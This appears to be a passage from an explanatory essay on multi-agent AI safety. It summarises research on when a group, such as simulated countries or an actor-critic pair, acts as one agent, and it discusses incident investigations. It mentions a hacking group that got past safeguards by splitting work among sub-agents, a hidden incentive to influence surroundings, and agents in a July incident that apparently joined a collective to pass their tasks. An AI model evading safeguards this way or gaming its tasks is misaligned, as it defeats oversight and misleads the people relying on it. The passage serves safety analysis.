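A common proposal is to test systems at more than one level. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* warns that safety properties often fail to carry over from single agents to groups. It cites a hacking group that got past safeguards by dividing a campaign among several sub-agents. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) likewise argues that components that behave well do not always produce good effects together, so someone has to assess the whole system's effects. Neither point requires deciding which level is the real one.

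We still need some way to choose between competing descriptions. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, propose treating a group as one agent if doing so successfully predicts what it will do, including after an intervention. The prediction must have some content, because anything counts as an agent if we say it is equally satisfied with every outcome, but we can't use that description to predict what it will do.

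They tried the idea on a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who vote on how much their country will pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict the new levels of pollution by treating each country as a single agent with its own preferences. For comparison, they also predicted that pollution would stay the same. They did this for three voting rules. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, roughly, people pay for the effect of their vote on others. Under median voting, the middle preference wins, and under "random dictator", a randomly chosen citizen decides.

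| Voting rule | Average error if each country is one agent | Average error if nothing changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.06 | 1.25 |
| Median | 0.14 | 1.25 |
| Random dictator | 5.08 | 4.65 |

Treating a country as an agent works very well under two of the rules but is worse than useless under the third. Some of the error in the last row is unavoidable, because nobody can predict which citizen the rule will pick. Jørgensen and colleagues offer the simulation only as a proof of concept, but it shows that how well a group fits the description of a single agent can depend on how its members make decisions, not just on an observer's preference.

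The same approach explains why examining only the parts can be dangerous. When a standard method for finding incentives is applied separately to the actor and the critic in the actor-critic system described earlier, neither appears to have an incentive to influence its surroundings. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, in a simple version with one decision, the pair can also be accurately described as a single agent that maximizes reward, and this agent does have that incentive. Kenton and colleagues had suggested the single-agent description without showing why it was legitimate.

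They also prove a limited result in the other direction. If no part of a system ever changes how it responds when the rest of the system changes, then, under certain conditions on how the two descriptions correspond, the parts can't add up to an agent that adapts. Engineers might use results like this to rule out some hidden group agents, though a system of fixed parts can still do damage.

METR has also called for independent investigations after incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would ask how an agent's reasoning developed, whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. Experiments on the models involved could help explain the July incident too. If the agents joined mainly to pass their own tasks, agents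 given tasks they can solve honestly should mostly stay out, but many should still join if the agents had come to care about the collective. That experiment may be hard to run, because OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that the main model involved was no longer available even to its own researchers.
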